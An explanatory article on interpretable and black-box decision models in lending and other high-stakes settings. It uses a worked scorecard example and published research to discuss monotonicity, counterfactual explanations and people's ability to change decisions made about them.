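# White-box and black-box models in high-stakes decisions: interpretability, monotonicity and recourse

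## What are white-box models, black-box models and recourse?

Lenders, employers, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to make or guide decisions about people, such as whom to lend to or which defendants to release before trial. A white-box model, or interpretable model, is one that a person can read and follow in full. A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The decision-subject is the person the decision is about, and recourse is their ability to change the decision by changing things within their power.

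One practical argument for using simple rules instead of complex models is that only simple rules let people who are turned down work out what would change the decision. The argument assumes that people can read the rule and that the rule is monotonic, meaning that a change for the better never lowers the score. A model can have either property without the other.

### From features to a decision

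A model takes in features, items of information about a person such as income or age, and combines them into one number, the score. A threshold then turns the score into a decision, so people on one side get one outcome and everyone else gets the other. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, illustrates the two steps with the body mass index. The features are height and weight, and the score is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Treating a score above 30 as a sign of diabetes risk adds a threshold and produces a rather crude classifier.

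A hypothetical lender will serve as the example from here on. It scores each applicant like this:

- start with annual income in thousands of dollars
- subtract 10 for each missed payment on record
- subtract 0.5 for each percentage point of the applicant's card limit in use
- add 4 for each year in the current job, up to five years

The lender approves applicants who score at least 45. Suppose an applicant earns $48,000, has one missed payment on record, uses 30% of their card limit and has spent three years in their current job. Their score is 48 − 10 − 15 + 12 = 35, so the lender refuses the loan.

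The threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Classification* explains that if both kinds are equally harmful, the rule with the fewest errors predicts whichever outcome has a probability above one half. A lender that loses more on an unpaid loan than it earns on a repaid one has reason to require a probability of repayment higher than one half.

Because thresholds change, researchers often evaluate a model's scores without setting one, using the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two borrowers who repaid scored 60 and 40, and two who defaulted scored 50 and 30, the repayer has the higher score in three of the four possible repayer-defaulter pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. The AUC measures only ranking, so two models with the same AUC can treat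 a given applicant quite differently.

### The main types of model

A points scorecard adds and subtracts a few whole numbers. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces one that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. The scorecard adds points for prior arrests and for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts one point for release at 40 or over. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. An algorithm chose the features and points from data, though it looks simple enough for a probation officer to have drawn up the scorecard by hand.

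A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Rudin gives an example that the CORELS algorithm built from Florida criminal records. The first rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, the second for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and the third for anyone with more than three prior offences. If no rule applies, the list predicts no arrest.

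Decision trees also consist of questions, but each answer determines which question comes next, until an answer leads to a "leaf" that holds a prediction or a score.

An additive model gives each feature a curve of its own and sums the results. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, write the general form as

f(x) = α + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

where α is a constant and each fᵢ depends on one feature only. A reader can plot every curve separately and see all that the model does. The hypothetical lender's score is additive. Three of its curves are straight lines, and the fourth, for years in the job, climbs for five years and then runs flat.

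Gradient-boosted trees are sums of many small decision trees. XGBoost is a widely used software library for building them. Its *Introduction to Boosted Trees* describes training as starting from a prediction of zero and adding one tree at a time, each chosen to reduce the error that the earlier ones left. A person's final score is the sum of their leaf scores across all the trees. Anyone can follow a single small tree, but a sum of many is hard to follow, and the sample code in XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* allows for 1,000 rounds of training with a new tree in each.

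A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and sends the result to the next layer. After a few layers, no one can say what an individual weight means in terms of income or missed payments.

A model's size matters at least as much as its type in determining whether it is a white box, though people often call the first four types "white box" and the last two "black box". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues against sorting by type. In Lipton's strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in reasonable time. An unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree fails that test, and a compact neural network may come closer to passing it.

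Rudin uses "interpretable" more broadly, for models whose form obeys a constraint that is useful in the domain. Rudin's examples include monotonicity, which is at the lightly constrained end of a spectrum that runs up to full transparency. This usage is reasonable for someone who wants to find faults in a model, but less helpful to a refused applicant, who may know that a higher income cannot hurt the application but not how much more income would be enough. "Interpretable" therefore means here only that a person can read the model.

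### Complexity and secrecy

According to Rudin, a model can be opaque because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or because it is proprietary. The standard example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner does not publish the formula. Experts designed it from surveys, without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would count as interpretable if the owner released it. A person might struggle to work through a form with 130 entries in reasonable time, as Lipton's test requires, but could at least check the steps.

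Publishing a model ends its secrecy but does almost nothing about its complexity, because a thousand decision trees are still too many for a person to follow. A model can also be secret from some people and not others. If the hypothetical lender kept its four-line formula to itself, the model would be a white box to its staff and a black box to its applicants.

When nobody can read a model, organisations often use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after the model is built. One type is the attribution, a number for each feature that indicates how much it contributed to one output. SHAP and LIME are the best-known attribution methods. Another type is the counterfactual explanation, which states changes to the features that would have produced a different decision. Rudin gives the example of a borrower who is refused a loan and learns that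 they would have qualified with $1,000 less debt.

### Monotonicity

A model is monotonic in a feature if its score never falls when that feature moves in its favourable direction and the other features stay fixed. In symbols, let x and x′ be two sets of feature values that differ only in feature j. The model f is monotonic (increasing) in feature j if

f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever x′ⱼ ≥ xⱼ

and this must hold for every possible setting of the other features. For a feature such as card use, where less is better, the first inequality turns round. Where a high score means high risk, as in much of the credit literature, the signs flip again and the idea stays the same.

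The definition requires that the score never falls, which is weaker than requiring that it always rises. A sixth year in the job adds nothing to the hypothetical lender's score, but the score is still monotonic in job tenure. Chen and Ye call this property individual monotonicity to distinguish it from pairwise monotonicity, which compares two features. Under pairwise monotonicity, for instance, a recent missed payment should count against a borrower at least as heavily as an old one.

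Most models with the guarantee have it for only some features. In XGBoost, a developer sets it feature by feature. The setting (1, 0), for example, prevents the score from falling as the first feature increases and leaves the second unconstrained. The share of constrained features can be small. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) treats five of 28 features as monotonic in a test dataset on loan defaults, and eight of 280 in another. It therefore matters which features a "monotonic" model covers, because a decision-subject gets no assurance about the rest.

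A nonlinear model can still be monotonic. A linear model changes the score by the same amount for every unit of a feature, whereas a monotonic model only has to keep the score from reversing direction as the feature increases. For a given body weight, for example, body mass index falls more and more slowly as height increases, but it always falls. Neural networks can be monotonic too. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, describes the usual method, in which the developer allows no negative weights and passes each unit's output through a function that only rises. Raising an input then never lowers the output of any layer, so it never lowers the output of the whole network.

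Readability and monotonicity can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Monotonic | Not monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| **People can read it** | Points scorecard, such as the hypothetical lender's | Rule list, such as the CORELS list |
| **People cannot read it** | Gradient-boosted trees with monotonicity constraints | Gradient-boosted trees without constraints |

The CORELS list takes only seconds to read, but its predictions, surprisingly, move both ways with age. A woman with two prior offences matches none of the rules at 20, so the list predicts no arrest. From 21 to 23 she matches the second rule, so it predicts arrest. At 24 the prediction returns to no arrest. Chen and Ye argue more generally that transparency does not guarantee a sensible model, and add that most monotonic models are not necessarily transparent.

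For the bottom row, XGBoost's guide fits the same type of model twice, without and with constraints, to simulated data in which the outcome rises with one feature and falls with another, with a wave added to each trend. The unconstrained model reproduces the waves, so in places its prediction falls as the first feature increases. The constrained model follows only the general trends. A reader can see this in the plots because the example has only two features. Nobody could check a model with dozens of features this way, and the constraint doesn't make hundreds of trees easier to follow.

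Much of modern lending also uses models from the bottom-left cell. Tan describes boosted trees with monotonicity constraints as the de facto standard in credit modelling, and reports that validation teams would reject a scorecard in which heavier use of a credit limit lowered the estimated risk, however well it fitted the data. Comparing only simple monotonic rules with erratic black boxes leaves out the type of model that a loan applicant may well encounter.

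### Recourse and what people can change

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model by changing features they can alter. This excludes appealing to a manager or campaigning for the lender to drop a rule, though either may change the result. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse*, found several overlapping definitions in the literature and proposed that recourse requires identifying both the profile that would have got the loan and the actions that would lead to that profile.

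Whether a person has recourse depends on which features they can change. Features a person can change, such as a bank balance, are called actionable, and fixed ones, such as birthplace, are called immutable. Karimi and colleagues add an intermediate class of features that change only as a consequence of something else, the way a credit score improves after regular debt payments. Ustun and colleagues describe features that can change in only one direction as conditionally immutable. Age only increases, for example, and a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one.

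The refused applicant has 35 points and needs ten more. An income of $58,000 would add them, and so would cutting card use from 30% to 10%. An income of $53,000 combined with card use of 20% would also bring the score to 45. Two more years in the job would raise it only to 43, and waiting longer would add nothing because the credit for tenure stops at five years.

The score would also be exactly 45 without the missed payment, so "You would have been approved if you had not missed a payment" is a true counterfactual explanation. But it offers no recourse, because the applicant cannot undo the missed payment.

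Ustun and colleagues point out that a model may provide recourse at one threshold but not at a stricter one. If this lender required 51, the applicant would reach only 50 by stopping all use of the card, and would also need more income or more time in the job.

The applicant needs the formula to do these calculations. If the lender kept it secret, the same routes to approval would exist, but the applicant would have to guess them.

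## Why should people be able to change a decision made about them?

The refused loan applicant may want to understand why their score was 35, to contest it, or to get a different result next time. The moral arguments for explanation and recourse support these three aims to different degrees, and so do readability and monotonicity.

### Understanding, contesting and changing a decision

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, use the example of a 65-year-old refused a bank loan to show that the main reason for a decision may not be something the person can change. Age weighed most in the decision, and the applicant would have got the loan if they were five to ten years younger. They would also have got it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. An explanation based on age gives the main reason for the refusal and may be grounds for a complaint, but the applicant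 can't change their age. They could work towards the debt and income targets, but an explanation that mentions only those leaves out the main reason.

Readability helps most with understanding and contesting a decision. An applicant who can read the hypothetical lender's formula sees how many points they lost for card use and the missed payment. If they paid on time, they can point out the error and show that they qualify for the loan. But they can't tell from the formula why the lender chose it, so an applicant who thinks card use shouldn't count at all also needs to hear the lender's reasons. Someone who wants a different result can use a readable rule to see how large a change they need.

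Monotonicity does very little to help people understand a decision. Someone who knows only that extra income never lowers the score can't tell whether income had anything to do with the refusal. Monotonicity helps somewhat in contesting a decision, because correcting an error that made a constrained feature look worse than it was can't lower the score. It helps most in changing the result, though the applicant learns only which direction to move, not how far.

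### Planning and autonomy

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, base their argument for recourse on the way people plan. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to look after a family. Being refused the loan upsets the whole plan. Such plans make sense only if people can expect to put things right when a step fails, and for that they need to know what would change the decision.

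Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe recourse as a "modally robust" good, the philosopher Philip Pettit's term for a good that delivers a benefit across a range of possible circumstances. A friend, for example, takes your side now and would also do so if things went badly. Similarly, a person has recourse if they could get harmful decisions reversed in many situations, including ones that never arise. A single reversal is only one use of this ability. Someone who gets one refusal overturned by luck lacks it, and has no good reason to trust the system next time.

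The argument is strongest for people with little to fall back on. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those said they could not find another. They also offer a Kantian version of the argument for readers who reject Pettit's focus on consequences. In this version, human dignity rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life, both of which require long-term planning.

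This is a good argument for predictable rules and for some remedy when a decision goes wrong, but a weaker one for recourse in the narrow sense, where people change their own features. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano use "recourse" more broadly, to include appeals against decisions based on faulty data, which are a way of contesting a decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh add that people can plan better once they know which possibilities are closed to them. The 65-year-old who learns that age was the obstacle can stop trying to qualify at this bank by paying down debt and try another lender.

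Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that an opaque system can undermine autonomy, the ability to shape one's life according to one's own goals, even when the system is reliable and fair. In Vaassen's example, an imaginary system called GOV-1 uses a questionnaire to select candidates for government jobs. It chooses better than any human team, applicants can demand a second assessment, and the government takes responsibility for its mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers, so a student who wants one of these jobs can't tell whether to go on an exchange programme, aim for higher grades or stay in the student union.

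GOV-1 is a convincing example of a harm that accuracy and appeals don't remove, but it doesn't show that the model has to be a white box. Vaassen thinks people need to know which changes to the inputs reliably affect the outcome, and that researchers may be able to discover this by testing a system from outside. Fragile patterns don't help, as in Vaassen's imagined case where a Twitter handle without numerals raises the chances of white women with foreign law degrees by 0.02% and does nothing for anyone else.

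A monotonicity guarantee is much more robust than that, because the direction of the effect is the same for every applicant. If GOV-1 were monotonic in grades and its owner said so, students would at least know that higher grades could not count against them. They still wouldn't know whether grades counted for more than the exchange programme.

### Informed self-advocacy

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a complex proprietary model for evaluating teachers, and used it to help decide whom to fire. Teachers could find no one to explain why they had lost their jobs. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues from cases like this that people have a right to explanation, which protects their interest in "informed self-advocacy". This means being able to represent their interests when others make the rules, adapt their conduct to the rules, and hold decision-makers to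 account for mistakes or unfairness. The right applies to powerful institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones that control access to important goods.

To adjust their conduct, people need to know the rule and what generally causes the outcomes it rewards, such as repaying a loan, but to challenge the rule or its application, they need the reasons behind it. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. Behm learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest rating, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants with so little evidence wouldn't have known what to make of it.

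Vredenburgh would require only a high-level description of the rules, together with free experts, such as welfare caseworkers, who can help people apply it. This responds to the objection that simple explanations may leave out whatever mattered, detailed ones are hard to use, and tailoring them to each person is expensive. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments shows that this approach can work. The system assumed that people earned their annual income evenly through the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal jobs. Once the general method was public, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

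That rule was easy to state, but Vredenburgh accepts that some complex systems may allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate descriptions. Whether such descriptions are enough, in Vredenburgh's view, depends on the stakes. If a high-stakes decision distributes harms or entitlements, the right prohibits opaque procedures that give people no opportunity to understand how to conform. Rough explanations are more acceptable when the decision distributes benefits.

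Vredenburgh's argument therefore supports white-box models more strongly than Vaassen's does, especially in criminal justice and welfare. A short scorecard also avoids most of the cost problem, because the institution can hand over the rule. But self-advocacy takes more than knowing the rule. Vredenburgh points out that someone who learns why the state denied them benefits can't get the denial overturned without an appeals process.

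### Control, blame and consideration

A more direct argument for recourse is that people cannot influence their own fate when decisions are based on characteristics they cannot change. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) raise this objection in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of their textbook. They describe the view that decision-makers are morally obliged to avoid such decisions if they can find an equally accurate scheme that leaves people room to adapt.

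If two models predict repayment equally well and only one lets applicants improve their chances, it is hard to object to the principle that a lender should choose that one, since the lender loses no accuracy. But the principle doesn't cover cases where that model is slightly less accurate, so its practical importance depends on how often such cases arise.

Barocas and colleagues also discuss culpability, the idea that people should not suffer for things that were not their fault. Many US states, for instance, limit how much car insurers can consider events such as the death of a spouse. The principle is impractical to apply in full because features such as income are only partly a matter of choice.

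Culpability and recourse can also conflict. A borrower who carelessly missed a payment is to blame for it but can't undo it, whereas a worker who lost their income when their employer closed down is not to blame but may be able to find another job. A lender that wanted to maximise recourse would ignore the missed payment and count the lost income, while one concerned with blame would do the reverse.

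Both arguments concern what the person can do or could have done. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue instead that decision-makers owe decision-subjects "duties of consideration". These duties are partly epistemic, concerning knowledge and evidence, and partly practical. Using automated systems sometimes violates these duties, which they consider a weighty reason not to use opaque ones. If they are right, a lender could wrong an applicant by the way it reached a decision, even if the applicant had no use for an explanation. That would strengthen the case for models that the lender's staff can understand. It would be a weaker argument for recourse, since a lender could consider an application properly and still refuse it on grounds that the applicant can't change.

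### Opaque humans and accurate models

Sceptics point out that human decision-makers are black boxes too, and that people accept a judge's ruling without inspecting the judge's brain. Barocas and colleagues reply that organisations rarely leave hiring, credit or admissions to one person's unaided judgement. They use formal rules and procedures, often with a chance to challenge the result, largely because individual judgement is inscrutable and prone to error. A model that replaces such a procedure should meet the same expectations. This reply works, but the sceptics are right that nobody needs every detail of the mechanism. A rejected job candidate usually gets a coarse reason, such as unconvincing references, and Vaassen thinks this is a sensible guide to what people should expect from a model.

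Ferreira goes further in *Inscrutable processes*, arguing that it is often good to follow guidance one can't understand. A child who stays away from a hot stove because a parent said so avoids a burn without understanding the danger. Similarly, patients rely on doctors, and a bank manager can rely on an algorithm to sort loan applications into risk categories. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour, and says that insisting on full understanding would deprive people of results they can't achieve alone.

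This argument is persuasive for the bank manager, who needs only a reliable recommendation, but less so for the refused applicant. Ferreira assumes that the process succeeds at its purpose, and concedes that people who don't understand it are bad at extrapolating to new cases. A manager may notice, for example, that customer reviews affect a business's rating but not know how much weight they carry. An applicant has to extrapolate to work out whether a different set of features would get the loan.

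Accuracy is a better reason to accept opacity, because mistakes harm the people a model assesses. Barocas and colleagues give the example of screening for child abuse, where a small gain in accuracy may mean fewer children in foster care. Complex models can also help people whom simpler methods overlook. Ferreira notes that lenders use them to assess applicants without enough financial history for a traditional credit score.

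Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants who would repay, a lender would wrongly refuse 130 using a scorecard and 100 using a black box. With the scorecard, the 130 can see how to qualify for a loan they should already have. With the black box, 30 fewer people are refused, but the other 100 have to guess how to qualify. Which is better depends on how many of the 130 could make the changes they need, and how long that would take. The black box would clearly be better for applicants if the gap in accuracy were large enough, but if there were no gap, the scorecard would be better because it offers recourse.

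Barocas and colleagues also warn against assuming that deployed models are very accurate. They put the typical AUC between 0.7 and 0.8, so the models make many mistakes that people could contest.

### Can a machine give reasons?

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, doubt that explanations of automated decisions do what the law expects of reasons. They identify four purposes of reason-giving: improving the decision, facilitating due process, acknowledging human agency, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. Giving reasons improves human decisions because an official who has to write them down tends to decide more carefully, but an algorithm makes no use of an explanation generated afterwards. Due process suffers because the usual techniques produce rough clues that laypeople can't interpret. Wasserman Rozen et al. also question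 whether a machine can acknowledge anyone's agency.

Finally, they find the authority that an explanation gives a decision more worrying than reassuring. People are more likely to comply with a computer's request when it comes with a justification, even an empty one. An explanation could therefore make a bad decision easier to accept without making it easier to challenge.

These objections are serious for post-hoc explanations but much weaker for white-box models. With a scorecard, the explanation is the rule that produced the decision, so an applicant can check it line by line. The people who choose its features and publish its points also have to defend them, which restores some of the discipline that giving reasons imposes on officials. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that there may be some such effect on designers, but expect it to be small. A lender could still present a bad published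 rule as authoritative, but critics could see what the rule was.

### Who has to change?

Recourse leaves it to the person who was refused to make the changes needed for a different decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think this can shift responsibility away from the institution. They give the example of a fire that spread because a building's materials broke safety regulations. A landlord who wanted to offer tenants actionable advice could truthfully say that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and installed fountains there instead. Telling the 65-year-old to reduce their debt is less absurd, but it also directs attention away from the bank's policy on age. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should aim first at understanding.

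Venkatasubramanian and Alfano share part of this concern. They warn that giving people burdensome advice implies that those who don't follow it have only themselves to blame, and suggest telling people plainly when even the easiest way to change the decision is probably too burdensome. Counting these cases would also reveal problems that individuals can't solve. They argue that society can pursue both recourse and wider reform, and note that the well-off already have recourse, since they can pay a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket.

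The objection is strongest when an institution gives advice instead of the real reason for its decision. A readable model makes this difficult. If the bank's scorecard deducted points for age, the applicant would see the deduction next to the points for debt, and could decide whether to save money or complain. Monotonicity doesn't protect the applicant in this way, because a model can raise the score for every reduction in debt and still deduct heavily for age. Neither readability nor monotonicity ensures that the applicant can afford the required changes.

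### Decisions that people should not be able to flip

For some decisions, a person needs a correct result rather than a favourable one. A patient would gain nothing from learning how to make a tumour look benign on a scan, but may still want to understand the diagnosis, and to contest it if the hospital mixed up two samples. Patients can also lower their risk of some diseases by changing their habits, but the aim is then better health, and the changed prediction only reflects it.

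Other decisions protect third parties. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano discuss a would-be pilot with poor eyesight who could qualify only by having risky surgery. Passengers have a strong interest in keeping the eyesight standard, so the lack of an easy way to meet it is no reason to relax it. The applicant still has as strong a claim as anyone to an honest explanation.

Even the demand for reasons is weaker when little is at stake or the facts are plain. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) gives the examples of a fishing licence and a ticket for a driver filmed running a red light. A simple description of what happened is enough for the ticket, as long as the driver can still appeal to a person.

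## Why does monotonicity matter to someone seeking a different decision?

An applicant who knows what would change a decision still has to do it, which can take months or years and may not go to plan. Whether the model is monotonic determines how the score can move along the way.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that people who are told which few features to change often can't jump straight to the recommended values. They move towards them in steps and may fall short, or they may overshoot because they can't control a feature precisely. Without monotonicity, a partial change or an overshoot can leave them worse off than when they started. For example, a model might favour people with two to four years in their current job over people with five or more. It might also count debt against low earners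 but in favour of high earners, so someone who earned more and then paid off a debt would lose points for paying it off.

### Gradual and imprecise change

*Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) criticises methods that treat a recommendation as a single step. A borrower might pay down debt first and then look for a higher income, and small errors at each stage add up. A planned rise of $1,000 might turn out to be $990 because of inflation. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes the change a method prescribes from the change a person makes. Someone told to earn $500 more may get a promotion that pays $505 more, or $499.95. Both papers model these errors mathematically and don't measure how real applicants behave, but people are unlikely to hit such targets exactly.

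A shortfall of five cents can matter because many methods look for the smallest change that would be enough, which puts the target right at the threshold. Pawelczyk and colleagues work out the consequences for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. If a person's errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that they miss the threshold is

1 − Φ(s / (σ‖w‖))

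where s is the margin by which the target exceeds the threshold, σ is the standard deviation of the error in each feature, and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of weights. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With no margin, s is zero and the person misses half the time.

The same calculation applies to the hypothetical lender if only income is uncertain. Suppose the refused applicant's final income has a standard deviation of $1,000 around the target. Aiming for exactly $58,000 fails half the time, compared with 16% for $59,000 and about 2% for $60,000.

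Near misses can still happen under a monotonic rule like the lender's, but the remedy is simply to aim a bit higher. With a non-monotonic model, aiming higher could itself cause the refusal.

Hamer, Perello and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Steps to Success*, suggest giving people directions instead of targets. An applicant goes some way in the suggested direction, reapplies, and gets new directions if the answer is still no. This suits the way people change, but a non-monotonic model can later require them to reverse earlier changes. In one of the paper's illustrations, the shortest route to a loan is to lower one's credit score and slightly increase one's bank balance. Hamer and colleagues avoid such advice by directing people towards the profiles of past applicants whom the model approved. A monotonic model avoids the problem because leaving the credit score alone would take less effort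 than lowering it and could not produce a worse result.

### How a sensible plan can backfire

Suppose the hypothetical lender changes one line of its formula so that two to four years in the current job earn 12 points and five or more earn none. The refused applicant has been in the job for three years, so their score is still 35. The lender tells them, truthfully, that they would have qualified with an income of $58,000. Their income then rises by $5,000 a year for two years, and nothing else changes except their time in the job.

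| | Income | Years in job | Score under original rule | Score under altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At refusal** | $48,000 | 3 | 35 | 35 |
| **One year later** | $53,000 | 4 | 44 | 40 |
| **Two years later** | $58,000 | 5 | 53 | 33 |

Under the original rule, the applicant easily passes the threshold of 45. Under the altered rule, they follow the lender's advice but end up two points below where they began, and would now need an income of $70,000 to pass. If they had only the lender's advice, they would not know that the timing of the raise mattered. If they could read the altered rule, they would know to get the raise before their fifth anniversary in the job, though they might not manage it.

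Reversals also occur in models trained on real data. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) trained several models to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam, using only their undergraduate grade average and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance test. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, a neural network gave those with a grade average of 2.7 a better chance of passing than those with 3.5. Among students with a grade average of 2.5, it gave those with an LSAT score of 10 a better chance than those with 15. If a law school used this model for admissions, some applicants could reduce their chances of getting in by retaking the LSAT and scoring higher.

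Wang and Gupta had 19,064 training examples and only two features, but some combinations of grades and test scores were rare, and the model may have fitted noise there. Gradient-boosted trees had the same fault, as did an additive model without constraints, even though a reader could have plotted its two curves. Wang and Gupta propose monotonicity constraints to enforce the ethical principle that a model should not penalise good attributes.

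### What monotonicity guarantees

To state the guarantees precisely, code every feature so that a higher value is better. Card use, for instance, becomes the unused share of the card limit. Write x ≤ y if profile y is at least as high as profile x on every feature. If the score f is monotonic in every feature, then

x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y)

because one can turn x into y by raising one feature at a time, and no single step lowers the score. Four useful properties follow:

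- Partial progress never lowers the score. If someone starts at x, aims for t and stops at y, where x ≤ y ≤ t, then f(y) ≥ f(x).
- Overshooting is safe. If t reaches the threshold and y ≥ t, then f(y) ≥ f(t), so y reaches it too.
- People can combine improvements. If a and b are both improvements on x, the profile with the better value of each feature is at least as high as a and as b, so it scores at least as well as either.
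- Anyone at least as good on every feature as an approved person also qualifies. If p reaches the threshold and q ≥ p, then f(q) ≥ f(p), so q reaches it too.

The third property means that two helpful changes can't cancel each other out, though their gains may not add up. Two changes that would each raise a score by ten points might raise it by only twelve together.

Monotonicity helps applicants even when nobody can read the model. A lender could publish a few made-up profiles that its model approves, and anyone who matched or beat one of them on every feature would know that they qualified. Monotonicity also gives applicants grounds to challenge a decision. If the lender refuses one applicant and approves another who is no better on any feature, it has made a mistake, changed the model or threshold in between, or taken something else into account.

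Overshooting can affect a loan's terms as well as the decision. Barocas and colleagues point out that advice on how to get a loan may lead only to an expensive one, and that a cheaper loan might require quite different changes. If the lender uses the same monotonic score to set interest rates, with lower rates for higher scores, improving further can never make the loan more expensive.

Monotonicity also makes vague explanations more informative. American lenders have to give reasons for refusing credit, but Barocas and colleagues note that a reason can be as brief as "length of employment", which doesn't show whether the applicant's was too short or too long. If applicants know that longer employment can only improve their chances under the model, they can work out that theirs was too short. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), model-risk staff at the bank Wells Fargo, argue in *Explaining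 Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that all credit models should be monotonic in the relevant features, and that refusals by models that aren't monotonic cannot be reasonably explained.

### Testing whether recourse exists

With a monotonic model, a single calculation can show whether a person can get a different decision at all, which is useful to know before recommending changes. Suppose each feature can vary within known limits, independently of the others. Let b be the profile with every feature set to the best value the person can reach. Every other reachable profile y satisfies y ≤ b, so f(y) ≤ f(b). If f(b) is below the approval threshold, the person has no recourse. If f(b) meets the threshold, changing to profile b would get the person approved.

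Suppose the refused applicant needs the loan this year and could raise their income to at most $52,000 and cut card use only to 20%. The missed payment and the three years in the job are fixed. If the applicant makes both changes in full, the score under the original rule is 52 − 10 − 10 + 12 = 44. That is one point short, so no combination of smaller changes can work either.

The test is unreliable without monotonicity. Under the altered rule, an applicant might be able to earn up to $58,000 and stay in the job for up to five years, with card use fixed at 30%. They would score 45 by earning $58,000 in their fourth year, but the supposed best point scores 33, which wrongly suggests that there is no recourse.

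Setting features to their extremes also helps to find which ones a person needs to change. One simple method tries each feature alone, then each pair, and so on until the decision flips. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, note that with a monotonic model it is enough to test each feature at its most extreme value. Even so, a model with 100 features would require up to 5,050 tests for a person who had to change two of them. Blanc and colleagues designed an algorithm that can be far more economical, using at most

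S^O(Δ) · log d

queries, where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest number of features that must change. S is the model's sensitivity, which is the largest number of features that could each flip the decision on their own for any one person. The total number of features therefore enters only through its logarithm, and the saving is largest when S is small. The algorithm works on any monotonic model, however opaque, and they prove that no other could do essentially better in general. The result is theoretical, and a change to the fewest features isn't necessarily the easiest one to make.

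### Explaining a monotonic model that nobody can read

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, use a similar idea to explain individual decisions. Their method needs no access to the model's internal workings, only that the model is monotonic in every feature and that someone can run it on chosen inputs. If the lowest and highest profiles in a range get the same decision, every profile between them must get it too, so two runs are enough to establish the decision for all of them, however many there are.

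Their example is a model that grades students. It uses the weighted average of the quiz (30%), the exam (60%) and the homework (10%), or the mark for an optional project if that is higher. A score of 9 or more gets an A. One student scores 10 on both the quiz and the exam and 5 on the homework, and doesn't do the project. The average is 9.5, so the grade is an A.

To explain the A, the method lets each mark in turn range from 0 to 10 and runs the model at both ends:

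- With 0 on the quiz the grade drops to a C, so the quiz mark is part of the explanation and goes back to 10.
- With 0 on the exam the grade drops to an E, so the exam mark is also part of the explanation.
- With 0 on the homework the average is exactly 9 and the grade is still an A, so the homework can take any value.
- The project can also take any value, because it can only raise the grade.

The explanation is therefore the quiz and exam marks, because any student with 10 on both gets an A. The method runs the model twice per feature, or eight times in total, and would need no more runs if the formula were hidden inside a neural network.

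A second version answers the question "Why not?" by finding a minimal set of features whose change could alter the decision. It starts with every feature free to vary, then fixes each one in turn at the person's actual value if a different decision would still be possible. Limiting each feature to values the person can reach makes the answer useful for recourse. Without that limit, the method might pick out the missed payment, which the refused applicant can't undo.

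Suppose this applicant could earn up to $60,000, stop using the card, and stay in the job for two more years. Their best possible score under the original rule would then be 70. Fixing their time in the job at three years reduces this to 62, and also fixing card use at 30% reduces it to 47, which is still enough. Fixing income at $48,000 as well reduces it to 35. The method therefore returns income, because raising it could be enough on its own. Whoever chooses the order determines which option the applicant hears about, because the method would have returned card use if it had fixed income first, then time in the job and finally card use.

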